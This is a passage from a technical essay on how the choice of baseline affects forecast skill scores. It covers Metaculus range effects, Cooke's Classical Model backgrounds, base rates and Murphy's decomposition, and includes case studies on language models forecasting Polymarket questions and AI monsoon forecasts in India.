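The padding also shrinks the better forecaster's lead. Someone who gives 80% to the correct answer scores 68 with two options and 89 with eight, so their lead over the 50% forecaster falls from 68 points to 23. The two forecasters stay in the same order on this question, but the difference between their scores counts for a third as much when Metaculus adds up scores across questions.

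### Widening the range

For numbers, the ends of the range have a similar effect. A flat forecast over a range of width $W$ has a density of $1/W$ in real units, so a forecaster with density $f(x)$ at the outcome leads it by

$$\ln f(x)-\ln\frac{1}{W}=\ln f(x)+\ln W.$$

If the question's author makes the range ten times as wide and nobody changes their forecast, everyone's lead over the baseline grows by $\ln 10$, or 2.30, which is 115 points with Metaculus's divisor. Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly from 30 to 70 and the answer falls in that interval. The forecaster gets about 46 points if the range is 0 to 100 and about 161 if it is 0 to 1,000. The extra 115 points are for ruling out values from 100 to 1,000, which perhaps nobody thought possible.

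Metaculus limits the effect by capping densities at about 35 times the full-range average, so nobody can score more than 183. It also mixes a small flat component into every forecast. These measures do little to offset ordinary differences in how wide question authors make the ranges.

Widening the range makes everyone look more skilled but doesn't change the ranking on a balanced panel. On an unbalanced panel, someone who happens to choose questions with wide ranges will look better than someone who chooses questions with narrow ones.

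The CRPS has the same weakness when evaluators rescale ranges. Alongside its yes-or-no questions, Metaculus analysed 88 AI questions with numerical answers, converting each range to run from 0 to 1. The community forecast had a CRPS of 0.096 and the flat forecast 0.172, a skill score of 0.44. Metaculus concluded that its forecasters had done considerably better on these questions than on the yes-or-no ones, where skill was 0.17. But the first figure depends on the ranges. On the rescaled axis, a flat forecast has a CRPS of

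$$\tfrac{1}{12}+\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

when the outcome is $x$. If the authors had doubled every range by extending both ends equally, the community's CRPS would have halved to 0.048, the flat forecast's would have fallen to about 0.106, and skill would have risen to about 0.55. (This ignores any outcomes outside the ranges.) The analysis does show that the community beat a flat forecast by more than luck could easily explain. The comparison between the two kinds of question is much weaker.

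### Flat on a logarithmic axis

Some questions have answers that could differ by factors of a thousand, and Metaculus can display these on a logarithmic axis. A guide to the Metaculus programming interface gives the code that places a value $x$ on an internal axis from 0 to 1. For a range from $L$ to $U$, it simplifies to

$$\frac{\ln\big((x-z)/(L-z)\big)}{\ln\big((U-z)/(L-z)\big)},$$

where the constant $z$ determines how strongly the axis bends. With $z=0$, equal distances on the axis correspond to equal ratios. Forecasts consist of cumulative probabilities at evenly spaced points on this axis, and the baseline has the same density of 1 on every question with closed ends. This implies that "flat" means flat on the internal axis, which in real units is a log-uniform distribution.

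The difference is large. On a range from 1 to 1,000, the two kinds of flatness distribute probability as follows:

| Answer | Uniform | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 to 100 | 9.0% | 33.3% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90.1% | 33.3% |

If a forecaster spreads probability evenly from 10 to 110 and the answer is 15, the Baseline score is +115 on an ordinary axis but only +2 on a logarithmic one, because the log-uniform baseline already gives values near 15 a fairly high density. If the answer is 100, the scores are +115 and +97, respectively.

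A log-uniform baseline is less sensitive than a uniform one to the top of the range but more sensitive to the bottom. Raising the top from a thousand to a million adds 6.9 to everyone's lead over a uniform baseline but only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the lead over a log-uniform one. Lowering the bottom from 1 to 0.001, with the top still at a thousand, hardly affects the uniform baseline, but it doubles the length of the logarithmic axis and so adds 0.69 to the lead over the log-uniform one. With $z=0$ the range can't start at zero, because the logarithmic axis would be infinitely long.

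### How Cooke's model scores experts

When forecasters are compared with a flat baseline by log score, changing the baseline's range or axis shifts all their scores on a question by the same amount, provided their densities stay fixed. In Cooke's Classical Model, the same change can shift forecasters' scores by different amounts.

Experts in the Classical Model usually state three quantiles for each quantity: the values they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the analyst then fills in a full distribution that adds as little as possible to these three answers. Fitting a bell curve would attribute beliefs to the experts that they might not hold.

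Hanea and Nane prefer that seed questions, which test the experts, come from the same field and have answers that become available shortly after the interviews. For a study of vaccination in 2030, for example, experts might estimate recent figures that an official report will publish the following month.

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, to which the expert has given probabilities $p_k$ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If a share $s_k$ of the $N$ true answers falls into bin $k$, the calibration statistic, in Calleo's notation, is

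$$T=2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 seed questions, three experts might do as follows:

| True answers in the four bins | $T$ | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
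| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |

The background enters only through informativeness, which is the relative entropy between the expert's distribution and the background, averaged over the seed questions. For one question it is

$$I=\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the share of the background that lies in the expert's bin $k$. The result is in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. An expert whose bins match the background scores 0, and one who squeezes 90% of the probability into a sliver of the background scores high.

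Each expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times informativeness, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. To set the cut-off, the analyst treats the combined forecast as one more expert and picks the value that gives it the highest product of the two scores. The background can therefore affect the weights twice, through each expert's informativeness and through the cut-off. (Critics also object that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule.)

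Calibration often affects an expert's weight more than informativeness does. The third expert in the table would need to be more than a hundred times as informative as the second to get the same weight. But the first and second experts' calibration scores differ by a factor of only 1.6, so informativeness can easily decide which of them gets more weight.

### Two experts and two backgrounds

Suppose the range is 1 to 1,000. Expert A gives 2, 10 and 50 as the three quantiles, and expert B gives 400, 600 and 800. With a uniform background, A's bins take up 0.1%, 0.8%, 4.0% and 95.1% of the range, so A's informativeness is

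$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.001}+0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.008}+0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.040}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.951}\approx 2.95.$$

The same calculation for B, and for both experts with a log-uniform background, gives:

| Background | A's informativeness | B's informativeness | A's weight if both are equally calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.95 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Log-uniform | 0.45 | 1.87 | 19% |

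The uniform background measures precision in units, while the log-uniform background measures it in ratios. A's outer quantiles are 48 units apart, about 5% of the range, and B's are 400 units apart, or 40% of it, so A is far more precise in units. But A's upper quantile is 25 times its lower one, which covers 47% of the logarithmic range. B's is only twice its lower one, which covers 10%, so B is more precise in ratios.

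If the experts are equally calibrated, the median of their combined forecast is about 18 with the uniform background and about 540 with the log-uniform one. The example is deliberately extreme. A's and B's ranges don't overlap, so at least one of them misses the true answer, and two experts who disagreed like this on question after question couldn't both be well calibrated. In a real panel, one of them would usually get a low calibration score. Experts who disagreed less could both be well calibrated, and a uniform background would then tend to favour those who give low numbers over those who give high numbers with the same percentage uncertainty.

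### Why the background does not cancel

Now score A and B with the log score. Suppose that the answer is 20 and that each expert's probability is spread evenly within each bin. Let $g$ be the background's density, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ the experts'. At an answer $x$, A's lead is $\ln f_A(x)-\ln f_B(x)$ with either background, because $\ln g(x)$ cancels like any other baseline in the difference form. Both experts face the background at the same point, the answer:

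| Background | A's log score minus the background's | B's log score minus the background's | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.42 | −2.08 | 4.50 |
| Log-uniform | 0.44 | −4.06 | 4.50 |

Informativeness makes no use of the answer. It averages over the expert's own distribution instead:

$$I_A=\int f_A(x)\ln f_A(x)\,dx-\int f_A(x)\ln g(x)\,dx.$$

A's last term is the average of $\ln g$ under A's distribution, and B's is the average under B's. With a uniform background, $\ln g$ is the same everywhere, so the two terms are equal. A log-uniform background has lower density at high values, which favors B because B's distribution is concentrated there. In this case $-\ln g(x)$ is $\ln x$ plus a constant, and the average of $\ln x$ is 2.58 under A's distribution and 6.33 under B's. B therefore gains 3.75 nats on A from the change of background, which turns A's lead of 2.39 into a deficit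 of 1.36.

With both densities held fixed in this way, the log-uniform scores are 0.56 for A and 1.91 for B. These are slightly higher than the 0.45 and 1.87 above because the model also fills in each bin to match the background. For example, an analyst with a log-uniform background spreads A's 45% between 10 and 50 evenly on a log scale. For the same reason, the log-score cancellation requires complete distributions from the experts. If the analyst fills in the bins to match the background, A's lead at an answer of 20 is 4.50 with the uniform background but 3.51 with the log-uniform one, because the analyst has in effect changed the forecasts.

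### How one expert can move everyone's range

Even with a uniform background, the choice of range affects the weights. Widening the range adds nearly the same amount to every informativeness score. That amount would nearly cancel if the model used differences between scores, but the model multiplies by informativeness, so the weights depend on ratios. Adding the same amount to two unequal scores brings their ratio closer to 1.

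Suppose a third expert joins and names 10,000 as a possible value, so that the uniform background now runs from 1 to 10,000. A and B haven't changed their answers:

| Range | A | B | Ratio | A's share of the two experts' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 2.95 | 0.56 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 5.14 | 2.67 | 1.9 | 66% |

A's informativeness rises by 2.19 nats and B's by 2.11, both a little less than $\ln 10$, because the top 5% of each expert's probability is spread over the added range. As the range grows, the ratio between any two experts' informativeness approaches 1, and the weights depend almost entirely on calibration. A single extreme answer has less influence when there are many seed questions, because the model averages informativeness over all of them. If the answer widens only one range in ten, it adds about 0.2 to each expert's average.

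This can happen because the experts' own answers determine the range. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% on each side. Without some extension, an expert whose lowest quantile was also the bottom of the range would have put 5% probability into a bin of zero width, and the formula would return an infinite score.

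The example above fixed the range at 1 to 1,000. Applying the rule to A and B alone, with a true answer somewhere between 2 and 800, gives the following results for different overshoots (the last row applies the 10% on the logarithmic axis):

| Background and overshoot | Range | A | B | A's weight if both are equally calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 1% | −6 to 808 | 2.65 | 0.51 | 84% |
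| Uniform, 10% | −78 to 880 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 83% |
| Uniform, 50% | −397 to 1,199 | 3.11 | 0.96 | 77% |
| Log-uniform, 10% | 1.1 to 1,456 | 0.49 | 1.86 | 21% |

The shape of the background matters a great deal here, unlike the overshoot, which makes little difference. The uniform ranges also include negative values, which are impossible for a quantity such as a number of deaths.

Very small answers can distort informativeness scores under a log-uniform background. Hanea and Nane describe experts who give 0% as their lowest quantile for a percentage, which under a continuous distribution would imply an impossible 5% chance of a value below 0%. If explaining the problem doesn't help, analysts usually change the answer by a tiny amount such as $10^{-8}$. This is harmless on a uniform scale, but on a logarithmic scale a quantile of $10^{-8}$ would stretch the 1-to-1,000 range from three orders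 of magnitude to eleven. A's informativeness would rise from 0.45 to 1.58 and B's from 1.87 to 3.10, reducing B's advantage from a factor of 4.2 to a factor of 2.0.

The effect on real panels is less clear. Calleo re-examined 45 published studies to test a separate problem, a weakness in the calibration score. Seed questions often share a cause, such as a recession that affects several countries' figures at once, so 20 questions may carry only as much information as 10 or 16 independent ones. Allowing for dependence of that size moved more than 5% of the optimised weight in 29% to 44% of the studies. The weights in many real panels therefore respond to moderate changes in the scoring. But the test changed only the calibration score, so it doesn't show how the weights would respond to a different background. Rescoring the same 45 studies with log-uniform backgrounds wherever the quantities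 are positive would test this directly.

### Cooke's method and language models

Researchers have begun to adapt the method to panels of language models, without necessarily keeping the background. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, asked models for probabilities on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro. They used 20% of the questions in each subject as seed questions and gave model $i$ a weight proportional to

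$$\exp(\tau\,\bar s_i),$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the model's average log score on that subject's seed questions and $\tau$ is normally 1. With $\tau=1$, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers.

Zheng and Zhang call this "Cooke weighting", but it uses neither the calibration p-value nor informativeness, so it avoids the problem with A and B. Subtracting a flat baseline's log score from every $\bar s_i$ would multiply all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to add up to 1.

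On a panel of seven models of varying quality, the weighted forecast answered 94.3% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 92.1% for a simple average and 93.5% for the best single model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it answered 87.8% correctly, compared with 83.8% for the simple average and 88.0% for the best single model. With three strong models of similar quality, majority voting was slightly more accurate on MMLU. These results support weighting models by log score when their quality varies. The experiment left out Cooke's informativeness score, so the results provide no evidence about it.

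Claims that one model is "more informative" than another also depend on a background, even an unstated one. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) compares prior distributions, which express beliefs before seeing data, elicited from language models. It describes GPT's priors as consistently more informative than those of Llama-based models. For correlations, GPT-4 gave a single-humped curve, while other models gave "bathtub" curves with probability concentrated at the ends.

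For a quantity between 0 and 1, statisticians would normally call the humped Beta(2, 2) distribution more informative than the bathtub-shaped Beta(½, ½), because it takes more data to shift. Relative to a flat background, however, the bathtub is more informative, at 0.24 nats compared with 0.13 for the hump, because it departs further from flatness.

### Choosing a background

The argument for matching the background to the quantity is that the background is supposed to represent ignorance. On a range from 1 to 1,000, a uniform background puts 90% probability on answers above 100. Few people would call that ignorance about, say, the number of deaths in an outbreak that might fizzle out or spread. Part of A's high score under the uniform background comes from saying that the number is small, which someone who knew nothing might also have thought quite likely. A log-uniform background is easier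 to defend when the plausible answers differ by large factors and people judge errors as ratios. The two backgrounds are almost the same when the range is narrow compared with the values in it, as with outdoor temperatures of 280 to 310 kelvin.

The objection is that every background depends on how the analyst expresses the quantity. Suppose a car uses between 5 and 20 litres per 100 kilometres, which is the same as travelling between 5 and 20 kilometres per litre. The probability that it uses less than 10 litres per 100 kilometres is 1/3 if the background is uniform in litres per 100 kilometres, but 2/3 if it is uniform in kilometres per litre. These probabilities conflict, so somebody who knew nothing about the car could hardly hold both.

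A log-uniform background gives 1/2 either way. It also stays log-uniform under squaring, as when a question changes from the side of a square to its area, but not when the zero point moves. Values that are log-uniform in kelvin aren't log-uniform in degrees Celsius, whereas a uniform background stays uniform under that conversion. Both backgrounds keep their form under a change of scale, such as kilometres to metres, but no background keeps its form under every way of expressing the quantity.

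Relative entropy, and so informativeness, stays the same if the analyst converts the background to the new units along with the experts' distributions. It changes only when the analyst declares a new flat background after the conversion. The background is therefore a substantive assumption about the quantity, and the analyst needs a reason for it that comes from the subject. Hanea and Nane recommend asking about quantities in the form that experts normally use, because converting to $1/X$ greatly increases the mental effort. That form also gives the analyst a reason for choosing a background, which could be uniform if doctors think in cases per year and log-uniform if engineers think in orders of magnitude.

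The analyst can also choose the background before seeing any answers, so a preference for a particular expert can't influence the choice. The ends of the range are harder to set in advance because Cooke's rule takes them from the experts' answers, although physical limits could sometimes replace them. If switching backgrounds changes the combined forecast substantially, for example by moving its median from 18 to 540, the analyst should publish both results.

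## Climatology and base rates

For a yes-or-no event, a climatology forecast is always the base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened. The evaluator has to decide which events are comparable. Suppose a town has two equally long seasons, with rain on 45% of winter days and 15% of summer days. Forecasting the year-round rate of 30% every day gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while forecasting each season's own rate gives 0.1875. Both forecasts are climatology, but a weather model that scores 0.20 has skill only relative to the year-round one.

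A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past events that count as comparable. Outside weather forecasting, the choice of reference class is often a matter of opinion. The base rate for a government falling by June could come from all governments, that country's governments or minority coalitions. In simulated worlds, evaluators can compute several alternative base rates. When a model states its confidence in its own answers, the natural base rate is how often those answers are right.

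A narrow reference class resembles the question more closely but contains fewer cases. If the town has records for only three days in each season, separate seasonal rates have an expected score of 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.241 expected from a single rate based on all six days. Choosing a period involves the same trade-off, because a long record has less sampling error but may describe a climate, or a country, that has since changed.

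### Including the outcomes being scored

Many evaluators take the base rate from the same outcomes they are scoring. If a share $\bar y$ of the events happened, always forecasting $c$ gives an average Brier score of

$$\bar y(1-\bar y)+(c-\bar y)^2.$$

The sample's own rate, $c=\bar y$, is therefore the best constant forecast in hindsight, but nobody could have known it exactly in advance. If the true rate is $\pi$ and the $N$ outcomes are independent, the sample rate has an expected score of $\pi(1-\pi)(1-1/N)$, while a rate estimated from $M$ earlier outcomes has an expected score of $\pi(1-\pi)(1+1/M)$.

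Over ten days in the town, the sample rate has an expected score of 0.189. A forecaster who knows the true rate of 30% has an expected score of 0.21 and so tends to look worse than the baseline. Over a thousand days the difference is negligible, unless the evaluator splits the days into small groups and uses each group's own sample rate as its baseline.

Using the sample's own base rate as the reference also affects forecasters' incentives. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a Brier skill score is proper if the base rate comes from other data, because the divisor is then a constant. If the base rate comes from the sample, the divisor also depends on the outcomes, and the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample.

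### Murphy's decomposition

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, one of which is the score of the sample base rate. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let $w_k$ be the share of forecasts that stated $p_k$, and $f_k$ the frequency with which those events happened. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

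Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

The proof starts with the average score within each group, which is $(p_k-f_k)^2+f_k(1-f_k)$ by the same algebra we used to show that the Brier score is proper. The average of $f_k(1-f_k)$ over the groups is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the resolution, which is the variance of the $f_k$.

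Since uncertainty is the baseline's score, the skill score against the sample base rate is

$$1-\frac{\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}}{\text{uncertainty}}=\frac{\text{resolution}-\text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

A forecaster therefore beats the base rate only if resolution exceeds reliability. Here are four forecasters in a town where it rains on 30% of days, so uncertainty is 0.21:

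| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Always 0% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.43 |
| 0% or 100%, when the true chances are 10% and 50% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.30 | −0.43 |
| 10% or 50% on the same days | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The second and third forecasters have the same negative skill, but only the third's forecasts contain any information about the weather. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always improve reliability but can't improve resolution. Correcting the third forecaster's probabilities gives the fourth row, whereas correcting the second's gives only the base rate.

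Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers a shorter derivation that works with other scores and baselines. Let $B(p)$ be the score of the original forecasts, $B(q)$ their score after recalibration and $B(r)$ the baseline's score. Then

$$B(p)=[B(p)-B(q)]-[B(r)-B(q)]+B(r),$$

and the three terms are again reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The baseline appears in the last two but not in reliability, so a new baseline can change how informative forecasts look but not how well calibrated they look.

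Siegert's example is a set of forecasts of average European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009. With climatology as the baseline, uncertainty was 0.215 kelvin (measured by CRPS) and resolution was 0.079. Temperatures had been rising, so a formula based on the previous summer was a stronger baseline. Using it lowered uncertainty to 0.179, resolution to 0.043, and the skill score from 0.36 to 0.23. Reliability was 0.0016 with either baseline.

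The split between reliability and resolution is less certain than the skill score. Siegert also converted the forecasts into probabilities that each summer would be warmer than the last, and recalibrated them in two ways. Sorting the 27 forecasts into five bins gave a reliability of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125, while fitting a smooth curve gave 0.010 and 0.113. The skill score was about 0.42 either way, because the choice of recalibration method changes both terms by the same amount.

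### Two islands

Suppose it rains on 10% of days on one island and 90% on another, and nobody can forecast the weather beyond knowing these rates. A forecaster who repeats each island's rate every day scores 0.09 on both. If the evaluator pools the islands, the base rate is 50%, the baseline scores 0.25, and the skill score is $1-0.09/0.25=0.64$. The skill score is zero when measured against each island's own rate.

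In Murphy's terms, the pooled forecasts have a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0.16 and an uncertainty of 0.25. The resolution comes entirely from distinguishing between the islands.

This is a simplified version of a simulation in *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006). The simulation had two islands whose temperatures were normally distributed with the same spread but different averages, and the event was a temperature above zero. The forecasts were random draws from each island's own climate, so they contained no information about any particular day. Yet the pooled skill score rose from zero towards one as the difference between the two averages increased.

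Pooling also makes real differences between forecasters look smaller. Suppose a second forecaster reduces the Brier score on both islands by a fifth, to 0.072. Its skill score is 0.20 higher than the first forecaster's when measured against each island's own rate, but only 0.07 higher (0.71 versus 0.64) when measured against the pooled rate.

One objection is that pooling redefines climatology, so the higher score is correct under the new definition. Hamill and Juras reply in their slides that evaluators can calculate skill this way but shouldn't, because the varying climate leads them to false conclusions. Their reply is persuasive for weather, where forecasters already know which island they are forecasting for. It applies less clearly to language models, because recognising from a question's wording that an event is of a rare kind is a useful ability. Scoring against a pooled baseline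 rewards that ability, so the evaluator needs a second baseline, with a rate for each kind of question, to test whether the model has any skill beyond it.

### Repairing the comparison

Hamill and Juras suggest several remedies. In one, the evaluator scores each island's own base rate as a forecast, averages those scores, and divides each system's average score by the result. The forecasts for the islands then have zero skill, and because all systems still share one divisor, their order doesn't depend on the baseline.

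Another remedy is to compute a skill score for each island and average the results. This also gives zero, but the baseline again determines how much each group counts. In the slides' example, two places each have a 5% forecast of heavy rain and stay dry. Their base rates are 5% and 25%, so their skill scores are 0 and 0.96. Averaging the scores gives 0.48, while pooling the errors first gives 0.923.

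A third option is to change the event from, say, "above zero" to "above this island's median", so that the base rate is the same everywhere, though this may no longer be the question users care about. Hamill and Juras also recommend running climatology itself through the evaluation first, to confirm that it gets a skill of zero.

They also found a large effect in real rain forecasts. They used forecasts of whether more than 5 mm would fall in a day, covering the contiguous United States in January and February from 1979 to 2003 on a grid with cells about 32 km across. Because the forecasts were yes-or-no, they used the equitable threat score, which is the number of correct "yes" forecasts (hits) divided by the number of cases in which that much rain was forecast or fell, after subtracting the hits expected by chance from both. Random forecasts score about 0 and perfect ones score 1. The score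 was 0.415 when they put all the cells in one table, and about 0.28 when they sorted the cells into six groups by how often it rained and averaged the groups' scores.

Much of this gap probably comes from weighting. Scores were higher where rain was common, and those places contributed more hits to the pooled table. Hamill and Juras isolated this effect in another simulation, with one island where forecasts were useless and one where they were good. When they raised the event's frequency on the second island from 3% to 26% of days, that island's score rose only from 0.42 to 0.53, but the pooled score rose from 0.19 to 0.50.

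In medicine, a base rate can be specific to each patient. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* examines algorithms that predict people's stress and happiness. Most people report much the same state from day to day, so always predicting a person's usual state is often right. An algorithm that has learned only people's usual states looks impressive against a baseline that predicts the same state for everybody. About 77% of the publications in the paper's review made that comparison. Where researchers reported personal baselines, the algorithms often improved on them little or not at all.

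### Hindcasts that borrow from the test period

Including the scored outcomes in the base rate helps the baseline, but in climate forecasting, information from the test period more often helps the forecasts. Researchers usually test climate models on hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates. Because the models drift towards their own typical temperatures, researchers subtract each model's average forecast and compare the remaining variation with the observed variation. This average is also called a climatology, but here it is used to correct the forecasts rather than as a baseline to compare them with.

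Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, tested nine models on El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. For their "fair" method, they calculated each model's average from 1982–1998 and tested the model on later years. For their "unfair" method, they calculated the average from the test years, which a real forecaster couldn't do. Using the test years automatically made each model's average error zero.

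For forecasts made six months ahead, the unfair version beat the fair version of the same forecast in about 80% of comparisons for four of the models. The ranking also changed, with florA and aer04 among the most skilful models under the unfair method and among the least skilful under the fair one.

A baseline shared by all systems leaves their order unchanged, but the unfair method can change it because each model gets its own correction. Some researchers defend the method because it treats every model alike, but the models whose bias had changed most between the two periods gained most from a correction that used data from the later one. In one model's fair forecasts, the change in bias caused an average error of about 1 °C, twice the departure from normal that defines an El Niño.

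Leaving out the years around each forecast, a common form of cross-validation, hardly helped. Risbey and colleagues removed as many as seven years at a time, but the remaining years still came from the test period and showed nearly the same bias. They grant that unfair hindcasts indicate how skilful a model could be without its biases. That is useful to the model's developers, but farmers who rely on the published skill will get worse forecasts than they expect.

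Even in fair hindcasts, the results can depend on which period is used for testing. With the original training and test periods, the models predicted the start of El Niño events better than a simple regression did, but the test period contained only about half a dozen such events. When Risbey and colleagues swapped the two periods, the models were only about as good as the regression.

### Language models on Polymarket

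*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) evaluates six language models against base rates on 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question and could not search the web. Half the questions resolved by the end of 2024, and half on or after 30 June 2025. The baseline for each half was a constant forecast equal to the share of the questions in that half that resolved "yes".

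On the later questions, the baseline scored 0.216, which implies that roughly a third of the questions resolved one way and two thirds the other. The skill scores below follow from the published Brier scores:

| Model | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
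| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.06 | −0.08 |

Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to only 1,152 of the roughly 1,500 questions, and the baseline scored 0.217 on those 1,152. All six models beat a constant forecast of 50%. The four Claude models also beat the base rate significantly, Qwen 32B was statistically indistinguishable from it, and Qwen 7B was significantly worse. The newest of these models came out in February 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

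Calculating the base rate from the scored questions themselves makes little difference here because there are so many of them. The earlier questions had an uncertainty of 0.233, which corresponds to a base rate of about 37% if "yes" was the less common answer in both periods. Using 37% as the baseline for the later questions would have raised the baseline's score by about 0.003.

Using one rate for nine subject areas could matter more. Three of the Claude models scored between 0.123 and 0.129 on weather questions, much better than 0.216. But if only 12% of those questions resolved "yes", for example, always answering 12% would have scored 0.106 and beaten all three. In general, forecasting each subject's base rate would beat forecasting the overall rate by the variance of the subject rates. This would match the Claude models' lead of 0.024 to 0.033 if the subject rates had a standard deviation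 of 15 to 18 percentage points. Half the questions were in a catch-all "other" category, so the nine subjects may not differ that much, but finer categories might.

Some of the skill could also come from memorized answers. Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026, and 480 of the questions resolved after Sonnet 4.5's cutoff but before that date. Any answers Sonnet 4.6 memorized helped it little, since it scored no better than Sonnet 4.5.

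Li and colleagues also report Murphy's decomposition for Opus:

| Questions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Resolved from mid-2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.10 |

Opus's Brier score was better on the later questions, but its skill was nearly the same. It was better calibrated on them but worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and these changes almost cancelled out. The Brier score improved mainly because uncertainty was lower. On the later questions, perfect recalibration would have raised skill to $0.034/0.215$, or 0.16.

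Brier scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare because the sets can differ in uncertainty. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, and describes this as approaching the 0.15 to 0.20 that superforecasters typically achieve on similar questions. But a score of 0.227 beats the sample base rate only if between 35% and 65% of the questions resolved "yes". The superforecasters' questions may also have had a different uncertainty.

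### Forecasting the Indian monsoon

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six AI weather models and one physics-based model could predict when the monsoon rains would reach different parts of India, which farmers use to decide when to plant. The main test covered ten large grid cells in central India from 2019 to 2024. It used new forecasts twice a week from early May and took the true dates from rain gauges.

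The benchmark has two climatological baselines. For forecasts of a single date, the baseline is each cell's average onset date from 1901 to 2024. For probabilistic forecasts, it is an ensemble with one member for each of those 124 years. If the rains began in a certain five-day window in 31 of those years, the baseline gives that window a 25% probability.

Both baselines include the years being tested. Masiwal and colleagues estimate that this changes the probabilistic scores by less than 0.1%. Removing the tested year from a 124-year average should change an ordinary Brier score by about 1.6%, which is still small.

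The AI model FuXi-S2S did well against the first baseline and badly against the second. For onsets up to 15 days ahead, it had a smaller average error, fewer false alarms and fewer misses than climatology, but its Brier skill score was negative.

These results are compatible. The benchmark gets a single date from an ensemble of 51 forecasts by averaging the members' dates, provided at least half of them predict an onset. This discards the spread, so an ensemble with a good average isn't penalised for overconfidence. The Brier score does penalise overconfidence, and the 124-year ensemble is a harder baseline to beat because it includes how much the date varies. FuXi-S2S's forecasts may have contained useful information but been too confident, like those of the forecaster who said 0% or 100% in the rainy town. The probabilistic models in the benchmark were generally overconfident.

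Chance is another possible explanation. Public forecasts from FuXi-S2S end in 2021, which leaves three test years and at most 30 onsets, many of them in neighbouring cells. The model did better over 2004–2021, but its training data covers most of that period. Masiwal and colleagues suggest that the negative score may result from the small sample or from ensemble members that were too alike.

The choice of test years also changed how hard climatology was to beat. Onset dates were closer to normal after 2019, and climatology's ranked probability score (a relative of the CRPS for ordered categories, where lower is better) was about 0.5, compared with about 0.75 for 2004–2021. A model that scored 0.45 in both periods would have a skill score of 0.10 after 2019 and 0.40 for 2004–2021. Adding 1965–1978 to the recent years increased the average-date baseline's error by about a day. With those years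 included, most models' forecasts for 16 to 30 days ahead were at least as good as climatology, although many had only matched it or done worse on the recent years alone.

In 2025 the Indian government sent forecasts based partly on two of the AI models, AIFS and NeuralGCM, to about 38 million farmers. That year the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, the average historical onset date was off by 6 days, while AIFS was off by 2.3 days and NeuralGCM by 2.5. NeuralGCM's Brier skill score was 18% over those 15 days and 4.7% over 30 days. Its ranked probability skill score over 30 days was −1.3%. Such an unusual season is a hard test for a forecasting model, but climatology is also likely to do badly in it.

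## Persistence, simple models and earlier models as the baseline

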